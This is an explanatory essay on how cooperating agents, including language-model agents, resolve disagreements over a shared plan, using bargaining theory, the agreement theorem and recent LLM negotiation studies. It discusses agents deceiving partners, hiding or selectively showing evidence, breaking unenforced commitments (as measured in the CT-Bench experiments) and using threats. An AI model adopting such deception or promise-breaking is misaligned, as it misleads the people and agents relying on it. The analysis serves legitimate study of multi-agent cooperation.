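# How cooperating agents with unequal capability and trust resolve disagreements over a shared plan

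## Two agents, one plan, and what each can do alone

Two agents often need each other to carry out a plan but disagree about which plan to choose. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, such as a person, a firm, a robot, or a program built on a language model. The disagreement is harder to settle when one agent is much better than the other at predicting and planning, because the weaker agent cannot easily check the stronger one's reasons. It is also harder when neither is sure that the other will keep its word. Economists study the problem as bargaining. Researchers in artificial intelligence began studying it in the 1980s, when they started to consider programs that act for different owners.

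Ada and Ben are two agents, and Ada is the more capable. Ben holds the money that either of two plans, A and B, needs. He moves first and either hands the money over or keeps it. If he hands it over, Ada chooses which plan to use it for. The payoffs measure how much each agent values each outcome.

| Outcome | Ada | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 9 | 3 |
| Plan B | 3 | 9 |
| No deal | 1 | 4 |

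A and B are *shared plans*, courses of action that need contributions from both agents. The last row shows the *no-deal outcome*, known in bargaining theory as the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if the shared plan doesn't go ahead. Ben prefers no deal to plan A because he gets 4 from no deal and 3 from plan A. Ada prefers either plan to no deal.

The computer scientists Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, give a more everyday example of a couple with one car. Alone, each would drive straight to work. Together, he drives her to her office and then goes on to his own, which means extra driving for him. They classify encounters by comparing the joint plan with what each agent would do alone. If the agents can reach both goals together, the encounter is cooperative when neither has to do more than it would to reach its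 own goal alone, and calls for compromise when one does. If the goals exclude each other, the agents are in conflict. Ada's and Ben's favourite plans exclude each other, so this scheme classes their encounter as a conflict, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that agents in conflict can still gain by cooperating up to a point.

### A single meeting

Suppose Ada and Ben meet once, know each other's payoffs, and have no court to enforce a contract. If Ben handed over the money, Ada would carry out plan A, because it gives her 9 and plan B gives her 3. Ben can foresee this, and plan A would give him only 3, so he keeps the money. Ada ends up with 1 and Ben with 4. Neither has made a mistake, but both are worse off than under plan B, which would have given Ada 3 and Ben 9.

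Ada would happily promise plan B beforehand. The promise does nothing for Ben, because when the time comes to keep it she does better by breaking it. (The payoffs have to include everything the agents care about. If breaking her word cost Ada more than 6 points' worth of discomfort, plan A would no longer be her best choice and Ben could safely pay her.)

This closely resembles what economists call the hold-up problem, in which one party has to spend money before the other decides how to treat them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a one-shot version. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but is useless to anyone else. Then the buyer names a price. After spending the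 money, the seller will accept almost any price, so a seller who thinks ahead doesn't adapt the machine. No seller adapted it in 288 games without a contract. When Yao and colleagues separately asked buyers what they would pay for a machine that the seller had already adapted, none offered more than $1,000.

Every seller adapted under a contract that fixed the problem by letting the buyer buy only at $15,000 or not at all. None did when the buyer could let that option lapse and make a lower offer. People are less consistent. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz with the same structure, the seller invested in 41.5% of pairs without any contract and in 67.2% with an option that still allowed a lower offer later.

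Removing the instruction to maximize profit left investment unchanged in the conditions that Yao and colleagues reran, which suggests the models weren't just obeying it. When they changed the numbers so that the buyer would take the option anyway and adapting only added cost, no seller adapted. This is evidence against a crude textbook rule such as "adapt whenever there is an option". The results come from only one protocol and two main models, but Ben's pessimism looks like a good forecast for agents of this kind, though too gloomy for people.

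### Trust, threats and the next round

Ben won't pay because he doesn't *trust* Ada to carry out plan B. Trust is one agent's estimate that the other is able to do its part and will do it as agreed. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) credits Castelfranchi and Falcone's work in the 1990s with the distinction between competence and willingness. Ben believes Ada is able to carry out plan B well but doubts that she will. More proof of her skill wouldn't help, because she could use the same skill to carry out plan A.

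Ben doesn't need much trust in Ada to make paying her worthwhile. If he gives probability *q* to her keeping a promise of plan B, paying her is worth 9*q* + 3(1 − *q*) to him, which is more than 4 when *q* is above one in six. But in a single meeting, he can see from her payoffs that she would break the promise, so *q* is zero.

When a partner breaks an agreement, it can be hard to tell whether it was unwilling or unable to keep it. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a board game, CT-Bench, in which two language-model players must spend coloured chips to cross coloured squares, and each holds chips of only one of the two main colours. Players could agree to spend chips on each other's later moves, but nothing enforced the agreement. On average, they failed to do so 32% of the time when the chips were due, ranging from 1%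 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. Some of these failures were deliberate, while others happened because a player had run out of chips. Both kinds harm the stranded partner equally, but they give it different reasons to be wary next time.

A *credible threat* is one that the agent would still want to carry out if someone tested it. Ben's threat to keep his money unless he can count on plan B is credible, because he would rather keep it than fund plan A. Suppose Ben could instead hand over the money in a form that pays only for plan B, and Ada threatened to do nothing on those terms. Her threat would not be credible, because carrying it out would leave her with 1 when she could have 3. The same test applies to promises, and Ada's promise of plan B is not credible because she would do better by breaking it.

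If the two expect to meet again, Ada has something to lose by taking Ben's money and still running plan A. How much she has to lose depends on the *discount factor*, the weight between 0 and 1 that she gives a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. With a discount factor of 0.8, a payoff of 9 next time is worth 7.2 today. The factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there is no next round, so it is effectively zero in a single meeting. The deal can last only if the factor is high enough that Ada prefers being paid again to running plan A now.

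### Why the abler agent can be the weaker bargainer

*Capability* is how well an agent can predict, plan and act. It is separate from the resources the agent controls. Ben has the money, however clever Ada is. *Bargaining power* is an agent's ability to move the agreement towards what it wants. Capability and bargaining power need not go together, and the easiest way to see this is to change the numbers one at a time.

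If Ada becomes so good at plan A that her payoff from it rises from 9 to 20, Ben still refuses, because he gets only 3 from it and can get 4 with no deal. Ada's temptation has, if anything, grown. If her payoff instead stays at 9 and Ben's no-deal outcome falls from 4 to 2, plan A becomes better for him than keeping the money, so he pays and the result is (9, 3). Ada's outcome rises from 1 to 9 because Ben can get two points less on his own, with no change in what she can do.

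Capability matters, but only through the payoffs and no-deal outcomes that the partner considers. If Ada's skill raised Ben's payoff under plan A to 5, he would willingly make concessions to get it. If it raised her own no-deal outcome to 5, she could credibly refuse plan B.

The board game isolates the effect of position fairly well, because both players were copies of the same model and so had equal capability. On the asymmetric boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed at least one chip from the first. When the players negotiated a transfer of points, the independent player did well by saying "take it or leave it", a tactic associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points, where reaching the goal was worth 20. When they negotiated over which squares to pay for, however, 49% of the agreements on these boards were symmetric, and the independent player did not gain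 significantly from having a contract. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to see the better route that a favourable contract would open. Without contracts, no model ever left both players on these boards better off than if they had not dealt with each other. A good no-deal outcome helps an agent only if the agent notices what it can do with it. That point is more likely to last than the failure rate itself, which may not carry over to current systems because the six models were older and mostly modest.

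More capable models create more value when they negotiate, but greater capability does not reliably win a model a larger share of it. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between buyers and sellers drawn from nine models by OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The flagships captured 98.9% of the available surplus and the weakest tier 91.0%. The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, against the same GPT-5.2 seller, lowered the buyer's share of the surplus slightly, from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's highly capable Qwen flagship kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' flagships, the worst result of all.

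The discount factor that the experimenters wrote into the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design could explain. But Liang and Xu cite Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings and the more capable agents consistently sold for more and bought for less. Those agents all came from one family of models, and Liang and Xu also found that more capable models did better within a family. So the more capable of two otherwise similar bargainers probably gets the better split, but capability seems a poor guide to who wins when the bargainers differ in other ways, as Ada and Ben do.

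### The same success, different beliefs

Now suppose Ada and Ben want exactly the same thing, but nobody knows for certain which of the two plans is better. Each gets 9 if they carry out the better plan and 3 if they carry out the other. The no-deal outcome is still (1, 4). Ada is confident that A is the better plan, while Ben gives that a probability of 0.3.

By Ben's estimate, plan A is worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8, and plan B is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2. He would contribute even if he knew Ada would choose A, because 4.8 is more than 4, but he'd think her choice lost them both 2.4 points. Ada thinks that insisting on B would lose them both nearly 6. If Ben doubts Ada here, he doubts her judgement, which is part of competence, and not her willingness, since she gains nothing that he doesn't.

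In this version, evidence can end the dispute. If it raises Ben's probability above 0.5, he will want plan A too, though it could equally change Ada's mind, since she may be wrong. In the first version, no fact about plan A would help, because Ben already understands the plan correctly and it gives him 3. But Ada has good reason in the first version to talk as if she were in the second.

### The end of the benevolent agent

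Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) wrote in *Deals Among Rational Agents* that virtually everyone then working in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of several programs that solve a problem together, assumed that the agents had identical or at least non-conflicting goals and would share information and do tasks on request. They named this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it. An automated secretary arranging a meeting with another secretary, for example, has to represent its own employer's interests. Even robots building a space station together, with a single shared goal, will clash over details when fuel runs low or parts drift off.

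In Rosenschein and Genesereth's model, each agent names the set of outcomes it would accept. If one outcome appears in every set, it becomes the deal; if several do, a fair arbiter picks one. The agents must then carry out the deal. In the first version of Ada and Ben's problem, leaving aside mixtures of the two plans, Ben names only plan B because plan A is worse for him than no deal. Ada would like to name only plan A, but she knows this would lead to no deal, so she names both. Plan B is the only outcome in both sets, so they get (3, 9). Rosenschein and Genesereth use the same method to get rational agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

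All of this depends on the word "must", because promises in their model are binding. If Ada and Ben can make binding promises, meeting only once is no longer a problem, though the deal is entirely in Ben's favor. Without such promises the model doesn't help, and most of the difficulty in the first version comes from not having them.

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) presents a formal model, SharedPlans, of what it takes for two agents to have a plan together rather than two plans that happen to fit. The model extends earlier work by Grosz and Sidner. In the paper's running example, Kate and Dan make dinner: Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. For this to be a shared plan, both must believe in the same recipe for the evening, at least in outline, and each must know that the other does. Each must intend that the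 dinner get made and that the other succeed with his or her part. Each part also needs its own plan. Because Kate intends that Dan succeed, she has a reason to tell him when she notices that they both need the same pan at seven o'clock. For every part of the dinner, the two must also have both halves of trust, believing that whoever has taken it on can do it and intends to do it.

Ada and Ben fail the model's first requirement because they have no agreed recipe. Grosz and Kraus require a group to have agreed procedures for choosing a recipe and for deciding who does what, but they leave open what those procedures are. They also let agents opt out. An earlier theory by Cohen, Levesque and Nunes forbade an agent to abandon a joint commitment without telling its partners. In SharedPlans, an agent that leaves will explain itself only if it has some other reason to, such as hoping to work with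 the same partners again. The model therefore describes well what Ada and Ben would have if they agreed, but it doesn't give Ada a reason to stick to plan B once the money is hers.

Ada and Ben have five strategies for reaching an agreement or managing without one. Ada can try *explanation*, which means giving Ben reasons or evidence that he can assess for himself. They can look for a *compromise*, which is an agreed plan, or a mixture or rotation of plans, that gives neither of them a first choice in full. They then have to settle how large a share is fair. Ben can use *withholding*, which means refusing the money, effort or consent that the shared plan needs. Either of them can use *deception*, which means deliberately causing a false belief in the other, whether through a lie or a true but misleading statement. Either can also use *self-modification*, which is a lasting change that an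 agent makes to its own goals, beliefs, decision rule or available actions. For example, Ada could change herself so that she would no longer choose plan A once she had Ben's money.

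## Finding out what the disagreement is about

The strategy worth trying depends on why Ada and Ben disagree. They may have different beliefs about which plan works, or different goals for whom it should serve. They may rate each other's ability differently, or disagree about what a fair division would be. All four can look the same from outside, since in each case Ada wants plan A and Ben objects. Hypothetical questions help tell them apart.

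| They differ over | Question for the agent that objects | Telling answer | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | Would you still object if you were sure the plan would succeed? | No | Explanation, shared evidence, a trial |
| Goals | Would you switch sides if you and your partner swapped payoffs? | Yes | Compromise, or withholding if no compromise is on offer |
| Ability | Would you still object if someone you rated more highly did the same job? | No | Comparing past results, dividing the work differently, or following the abler agent |
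| Fairness | Would you take the same payoff if your partner got less? | Yes | Agreeing on a rule for dividing the gains before discussing amounts |

Ben's answer to the question about belief would show which version of the problem he and Ada face. He would answer no if they wanted the same thing, and yes under the original payoffs.

A lottery can isolate a dispute over fairness. Suppose Ada and Ben can bind themselves to one with a three-in-four chance of plan A and a one-in-four chance of plan B. On average Ada gets 7.5 and Ben gets 4.5, half a point more than he gets with no deal. If Ben rejects the lottery but would accept a deal that gave them 4.5 each, he objects to the division.

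Doubts about ability are beliefs too, but facts about the plan don't settle them. They often underlie disputes that seem to be about something else. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson argue that people disagree partly because they start out assuming they reason better than others, an assumption people criticize in others.

Checking that both agents have the same plan in mind also helps. *Position* (2025), a paper on systems built from several language models, gives the example of self-driving cars that receive an alert to slow down because of road conditions and interpret it differently.

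### Two doctors with the same aim

*The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009), a post by MBlume on the forum LessWrong, describes two doctors in a village with an epidemic. One is more than 99% certain that the disease is malaria, and the other is just as certain that it is bird flu. A third doctor, who knows which it is, puts them in separate rooms. He offers each a choice between 5,000 units of medicine for the disease that doctor believes is present and 10,000 units for the other disease. All the medicine they choose goes to the village.

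| | Colleague takes 5,000 bird-flu units | Colleague takes 10,000 malaria units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Malaria doctor takes 5,000 malaria units** | 5,000 malaria, 5,000 bird flu | 15,000 malaria, 0 bird flu |
| **Malaria doctor takes 10,000 bird-flu units** | 0 malaria, 15,000 bird flu | 10,000 malaria, 10,000 bird flu |

The malaria doctor expects to help more patients by taking the malaria medicine, whatever his colleague does. If he gives malaria a probability *p*, the small package of malaria medicine adds 5,000*p* useful units on average and the large package of bird flu medicine adds 10,000(1 − *p*), so he prefers the small package whenever *p* is above two-thirds. His colleague reasons the same way about bird flu, so the village gets 5,000 useful units whichever disease it has. Both doctors can see, without changing their minds about the diagnosis, that the village would get 10,000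 in either case if each took the medicine for the disease he thinks less likely.

Their shared goal doesn't prevent the loss because agents act on the results they expect, and those depend on beliefs as well as goals. The malaria doctor effectively counts only the malaria medicine and his colleague only the bird-flu medicine, so they choose as they would if they really wanted different things. (The village has to be large enough for the extra medicine to matter. As one commenter noted, with fewer than 5,000 patients there is no dilemma.)

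MBlume thinks the doctors should cooperate, and defends this in a harsher case in *The True Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*. A creationist and an atheist face a meteor strike, and how many people survive depends on their choices and on the true age of the Earth. One commenter filled in the numbers for the case where the atheist is right. If both follow their own beliefs, 1 billion people live, and if both cooperate, 2 billion do. If the atheist follows his belief while the creationist cooperates, 3 billion live, which the creationist would also have wanted if he had known the truth. The betrayed player in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no such reason to be glad. Another commenter asked why the atheist should let a billion people die for the sake of cooperating.

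That objection succeeds if the two can't influence each other's choices. The atheist estimates that he loses a billion lives by cooperating, whatever the creationist does. MBlume's argument still shows that both would want a binding agreement if they could get one. If the doctors can talk, they can do better still by pooling their evidence. If they then agree that either disease has a probability above two-thirds, they should take 15,000 units of the medicine for it. Otherwise, they should take 10,000 units of each medicine.

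### Would agents with identical goals fight?

Contributors to an online forum have debated a harder case, in which agents merge their goals completely but specialize so deeply that they can't follow each other's work. For example, a decision theorist might claim to know something about the future of AI that machine-learning researchers don't accept, and neither side could explain its reasons to the other. The contributor who raised the case suspected that each side would be tempted to impose its own view where their fields overlap, and asked whether they would settle the disagreement any differently from agents with different values.

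Some answered that such agents wouldn't fight. They cited Aumann's agreement theorem, which is roughly that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions can't keep disagreeing. One said that people reach this kind of agreement constantly, and gave the example of their father believing them when they told him floods had stopped the train to Bergen. Another thought that agents able to redesign themselves would merge their memories and let the combined mind decide.

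Others were less hopeful, because two agents can exchange information and still disagree if one doesn't find the other credible enough to believe its report. The original questioner added that specialists can't keep their knowledge the same, because specializing is useful precisely when it increases the differences in what they know.

For agents like Ada and Ben, the less hopeful answer seems right. Shared goals remove many reasons to lie, but they don't help Ben judge whether Ada knows what she is talking about. In a commenter's version of the two doctors example, both doctors are skilled, but each has evidence at the 99.5% level for his own diagnosis and equally strong, misleading evidence that the other is incompetent. On the commenter's figures, each remains about 99.5% sure after hearing the other's diagnosis, because he attributes it to incompetence. Comparing their track records would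 help them more than arguing further about symptoms.

Agents with the same goals can still have reason to hide evidence from each other. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who shares the decision maker's preferences but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The adviser can't falsify evidence but can withhold it, and typically withholds some.

To see why, suppose Ada and Ben want the same thing, but Ada thinks the probability that plan A is the better plan is 0.98, while Ben thinks it is 0.3. Ada privately runs a trial that identifies the better plan three times in four, and the result favours plan B. Her probability falls only to 0.94. If Ben saw the result, his would fall to 0.125. Plan A would then be worth 0.125 × 9 + 0.875 × 3 = 3.75 to him, and he would keep his money. Ada still expects plan A to give each of them about 8.7, so she hides the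 result, believing that this helps Ben.

Disagreement also has a benefit. Che and Kartik find that an adviser who wants to change the decision maker's mind works harder to find evidence, and that an adviser who disagrees only slightly withholds very little of it. A decision maker with a wide choice of advisers should therefore pick one who disagrees a little.

### Agreeing to a trial

Agents can learn more from a trial than from a hypothetical question if both agree to the trial in advance and both will see the result. When agents sincerely disagree about a fact, each expects new evidence to move the other's view toward its own. In the trial above, Ada expects Ben's probability to rise from 0.3 to about 0.45 on average, while Ben expects hers to fall slightly, to about 0.96. An agent that is misrepresenting the facts has less to gain from an accurate trial.

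But refusing a trial doesn't prove bad faith. Ben values plan A at 4.8 before any trial, which is enough for him to pay, so Ada could only lose his payment by agreeing to one. If he had started with a probability of 0.1, he would have valued plan A at 3.6 and refused to pay, and Ada would have asked for a trial. In *Authority versus Persuasion*, Van den Steen (2008) describes the same risk for managers. An employee who would have obeyed an order may refuse if the manager's attempt to persuade him turns up evidence for his own side.

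People may also think a trial won't achieve much. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) asked participants to predict how new evidence would change another person's mind. When the two began with different beliefs, participants expected the evidence to move the other person towards the participant's view, even on politically charged statements. They expected barely any more movement from more accurate evidence, although in theory they should have expected much more.

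### How much of the loss comes from conflicting goals

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate the losses that conflicting aims cause from those that lack of ability causes. In a delegation game, people hand their decisions to machines, which then deal with one another. For example, a self-driving car might take the motorway when its passenger wanted the scenic route, or two cars might both choose the motorway and cause a jam. Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each with a maximum of 1:

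- *Individual alignment* compares a machine's preferences with those of the person it acts for, after putting both on the same scale. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- *Individual capability* is 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is the fraction of the payoff within its reach that a machine fails to get, given what the others do.
- *Collective alignment* measures how close each machine's preferences are to the welfare of the whole group. It is 1 when they all have the same preferences.
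- *Collective capability* (CC) measures how far the machines get beyond what they would achieve by each pursuing its own interest, as a fraction of the most they could gain by cooperating.

The main theorem limits how far people's average payoff can fall short of the best available. The limit depends on how badly the machines' goals match their owners', on the machines' individual mistakes and on their failure to cooperate, with a correction for differences in how strongly each side's preferences count. For agents such as Ada and Ben, who act for themselves, it reduces to

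shortfall ≤ (*w*₀ − *w*ε) + (1 − CC)(*w*\* − *w*₀).

Here *w*\* is the best average payoff the agents could reach. *w*₀ is the worst average they could end up with if each did the best it could for itself given the other's choice, and *w*ε is the same worst average for agents that make mistakes of size *ε*. The closer collective alignment is to 1, the smaller the gap has to be between *w*\* and the ideal, in which every agent gets its favourite outcome at once.

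With the original payoffs, Ada and Ben would each like 9, so their ideal average is 9. Either plan gives an average of 6, and no deal gives 2.5. They make no mistakes, so the 6.5-point gap between the ideal and no deal has two causes. They lose 3 points because their goals conflict, and no amount of skill can recover those. They lose the other 3.5 because they fail to cooperate. They could recover these points by making promises binding, but not by getting better at planning individually.

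Agents with similar goals can still get a bad result. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which the agents' goals are arbitrarily close to identical and each agent plays perfectly, yet in the only stable outcome the agents miss out on nearly everything they could have gained. In other games, tiny mistakes move the agents from the ideal outcome almost to the worst one.

In tests on small random games, people's welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy when there are few outcomes. Alignment was also much easier to estimate. Observed payoffs show whether two agents want the same things, but judging their capability requires knowing what they could have achieved and didn't. This advantage may disappear in a real negotiation, where agents may hide their payoffs.

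### Arguing over interests, bargaining over facts

If Ada and Ben mistake a conflict of interest for a difference in belief, they can argue indefinitely. Ada keeps arguing that plan A will work, which Ben never doubted. A typical sign is that he concedes her points without changing his position, or raises a new objection as soon as she answers the old one.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and bargain over a question of fact. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models blended their members' views instead of relying on the expert, even when told who the expert was. The paper suggests that training models to be agreeable is partly responsible, but it didn't test this. Blending views also seems to protect the teams from members who try to mislead them. When agents bargain over a fact, their answer tends to land between the opening positions, and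 none of them can give a reason for it. Splitting the difference can still be sensible when no evidence is available, as with the doctors' 10,000 units of each medicine.

Misdiagnosis can also lead to a remedy that makes things worse. The usual remedy for conflicting goals is to give an agent a larger stake in success. *Too Motivated?* (Van den Steen, 2005) shows that this can backfire when people disagree about what will succeed, because someone who cares more about the result is more willing to disobey and follow his own view. When Ada and Ben want the same thing, Ben expects plan A to earn him 2.4 points less than plan B. If forcing plan B through carried a 3-point penalty, he wouldn't do it. If the payoffs from both plans doubled and the penalty stayed the same, he would expect plan A to earn him 4.8 points less and would force plan B through.

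*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) proposes automating part of the diagnosis for groups of language-model agents by comparing their reasoning as well as their conclusions. The paper treats similar reasoning with different conclusions as the strongest sign of a difference in values. This is useful for initial sorting, but if Ada and Ben described both plans identically and differed only in the probabilities they gave them, it could mistake their disagreement for one about values.

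### Why an agent may disguise its objection

With the original payoffs, Ada gains by presenting her interest as a fact. If she claims that plan A will give Ben 9, he will pay if he thinks the claim has more than a one-in-six chance of being true, the same threshold as for her promise of plan B. If she admitted that she wanted plan A for herself, he would ask for something in return. Ben may want to present a doubt about the facts as a preference. If he distrusts Ada's forecast but can't say what is wrong with it, he may say that he prefers plan B, because a preference is harder for her to refute than a forecast. He may also call her plan risky to avoid calling her incompetent.

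Honest agents can't always find out what they disagree about by telling each other what they want. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's analysis of conflict between advanced AI systems, points out that disclosure depends on what an agent can prove as well as on its incentives. Even an agent with explicitly written goals might struggle to prove how much it prefers peace to conflict.

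If Ada and Ben can transfer payoffs and enforce a guarantee, Ben can ask Ada to promise to make up the difference if plan A gives him less than 9 points. If Ada sincerely believes there is a 0.98 chance that plan A is better for both of them, she expects to give him only 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 points on average. If she knows that plan A will give him 3, she would have to give him 6 of her 9 points, which would leave her no better off than under plan B.

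## Explaining one's reasons to the other agent

A guarantee lets Ben accept plan A without learning why Ada prefers it. If she explained her reasons instead, he might come to prefer it too, and she wouldn't have to promise him anything. This works only if Ada knows something Ben doesn't, which may be the case when both want the better plan but disagree about which one it is.

### Why honest reasoners should end up agreeing

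The agreement theorem mentioned earlier, which the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976, requires three things of the two agents:

- They have a *common prior*. Before seeing any evidence, both would give every possibility the same probability.
- They are *Bayesian*, which means that they revise their probabilities by exactly as much as the evidence warrants.
- Their opinions are *common knowledge*. Each knows what the other thinks, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

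Their probabilities must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and haven't shown each other any of it.

The theorem does not specify how agents reach agreement. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) credits Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis with showing that agents can do so by taking turns telling each other their current probabilities.

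Suppose a leak is equally likely to be in any of nine sections of pipe, and two agents want to know whether it is in either section 3 or 4. Agent 1 can detect only whether the leak is in sections 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Agent 2 can detect only whether it is in sections 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The leak is actually in section 1.

| Speaker | Sections the speaker thinks possible | Probability it states | What the statement rules out |
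| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where it would have said 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where it would have said 0 |
| Agent 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 4, where it would have said 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | Nothing more |

Agent 2 changes its mind because agent 1 says 1/3 twice. If the leak had been in section 4, agent 1 would have known once agent 2's answer ruled out sections 5 and 6, so agent 2 can infer from the repetition that the leak is not in section 4. Agent 2's answer told agent 1 nothing new about the leak, but without that answer agent 2 would have learned nothing from the repetition.

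This only works if both agents reason carefully. If they stop after two statements, they still disagree even though each has heard the other's opinion, because hearing an opinion once doesn't make it common knowledge. If agent 2 mistakes agent 1's repeated 1/3 for stubbornness, it stays at 1/2. Agent 2 also has to know what agent 1's instruments can distinguish and believe that agent 1 is reporting honestly.

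The common prior is the hardest premise to do without, because more talk of this kind doesn't make up for its absence. Suppose agent 2 thinks section 3 is four times as likely to leak as any other section, and both agents know they differ on this. Agent 1 says 1/3, agent 2 says 5/7, agent 1 repeats 1/3, and agent 2 comes down to 2/3, after which neither changes its answer. Both now know that the leak is in section 1, 2 or 3, and they have the same information about it, but agent 2's probability is still twice agent 1's.

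If agent 2 has a reason for suspecting section 3, such as an old repair, that reason is evidence and agent 1 should hear it. Similarly, Ada's 0.98 and Ben's 0.3 may come from different evidence or from different starting points. The theorem gives them reason to hope for agreement only if the difference comes from evidence, and they are more likely to find out whether it does by asking each other for reasons than by repeating their numbers.

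### How much they have to tell each other

Agents who share only their opinions can also agree too soon. Suppose Ada and Ben run independent tests, each equally likely to come out positive or negative, and plan A is the better plan exactly when the two results match. After seeing only her own result, Ada gives a probability of 0.5 that plan A is better, and Ben does the same after seeing his. They agree immediately, and repeating their opinions would never change them. If they told each other their results, they would know which plan was better.

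Bedaywi and colleagues show how bad such agreements can be. They study agents that want the same thing, see different evidence and must choose an action, with a maximum payoff of 1. In some of these problems, the agents agree at once on what to do but get a payoff of only 2^(−*c*/2), where *c* is the number of bits in the shortest fully successful exchange. If *c* is 10, they get 1/32.

The agents can keep talking until nothing further would change their choice, but this guarantees no more than the same amount. It can also take a number of rounds proportional to the number of observations an agent might have made. An agent with a million possible observations could instead report exactly what it saw in 20 bits.

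As an alternative, Bedaywi and colleagues give an efficient method that sorts each agent's possible observations into classes by how they bear on the decision. Each agent then tells the other only which class its observation falls into. The length of the exchange doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, though it grows exponentially with *c*. The method assumes a known probability for every combination of observations, so it still needs a common prior.

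Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops that assumption. In his model, *N* agents must agree on *M* questions to within *ε*, with a probability of failure of at most *δ*, when each question involves up to *D* possible states of the world. He gives a procedure that needs at most on the order of

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²)

messages. For two agents and one question, this is on the order of *D* + 1/(*ε*²*δ*²). The first term is the cost of arriving at a common prior, and the second is the cost of agreeing once they have one. If the choice between plans A and B depended on 20 yes-or-no facts, *D* would be about a million. Nayebi also proves that, for a broad class of procedures, the number of bits must in the worst case grow with *D* multiplied by the distance between the agents' priors.

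However, his upper bound looks too optimistic for some disagreements. The proof requires that whenever two agents disagree, one will soon send a message that surprises the other. That doesn't happen in the second leak example. Once both agents know that the leak is in section 1, 2 or 3, neither tells the other anything new, and they still disagree. The bound seems reliable only where the agents' combined observations can settle the question. The lower bound doesn't have this problem, and it gives Ada a good reason to concentrate on the few facts that could change Ben's choice instead of trying to convince him of her whole view of the world.

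### Evidence that Ben can check

Ada doesn't have to raise Ben's probability to her own 0.98, only to just above 0.5.

Ben gives plan A a probability of 0.3 of being the better plan, which is odds of 3 to 7. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if A is the better plan than if B is. To reach even odds, Ben needs evidence with a ratio of at least 7/3, or about 2.3. The trial described earlier identifies the better plan three times in four, so a result in favour of plan A has a ratio of 3 and would raise his odds to 9 to 7, a probability of 0.56.

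If Ben can check the evidence himself, this calculation is the same whatever he thinks of Ada's honesty. He could believe that she lies constantly, and a trial that he watched would still count for just as much. (Her bare word is different, because its weight depends on how likely she would be to say the same thing if it were false.)

Ben also has to know how the evidence reached him. Suppose Ada runs the trial twice in private and shows him one favourable result if she gets any. She will have one to show 15 times in 16 if A is better, and 7 times in 16 if B is better. The ratio is now 15/7, or about 2.1, which leaves Ben's probability that A is better at 0.48, just short of even odds. The result he sees is genuine in both cases, but it persuades him only if he knows that there was one trial or that he has seen them all.

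### Arguments designed for artificial agents

Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, designed a negotiating program that responds to a refusal with an argument. They rank its six types of argument from mildest to most aggressive and illustrate them with robots prospecting on Mars.

| Type of argument | What one robot might tell another |
| --- | --- |
| Prevailing practice | Another robot worked in this heat and was fine. |
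| Counterexample | You worked in worse heat two days ago and were fine. |
| Past promise | You said you would do this in return for my help. |
| Self-interest | If we both dig here at once, neither of us will get anything. |
| Future reward | Lend me your camera and I'll sort your samples. |
| Threat | Lend me your camera or I'll smash the lens. |

The program tries the mildest argument first and moves to a stronger one after each refusal. It can use mild arguments regularly because they have few drawbacks, but threats become less persuasive if nobody carries them out.

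An agent explains its reasons when it appeals to prevailing practice, offers a counterexample or appeals to the listener's self-interest, because each of these gives the listener a claim to check. Rewards and threats are not explanations, because they change what the listener will get without changing what it believes about the plan.

Before the listening program accepts an argument, it checks whether the other robot really did survive the heat, or whether the requested action would serve the listener's own desires. If the argument fails this check and the action conflicts with the listener's current goals, it refuses. If the argument passes and there is no conflict, it agrees. Otherwise it makes a slower calculation, comparing what it would achieve, and with how much work, if it agreed or refused.

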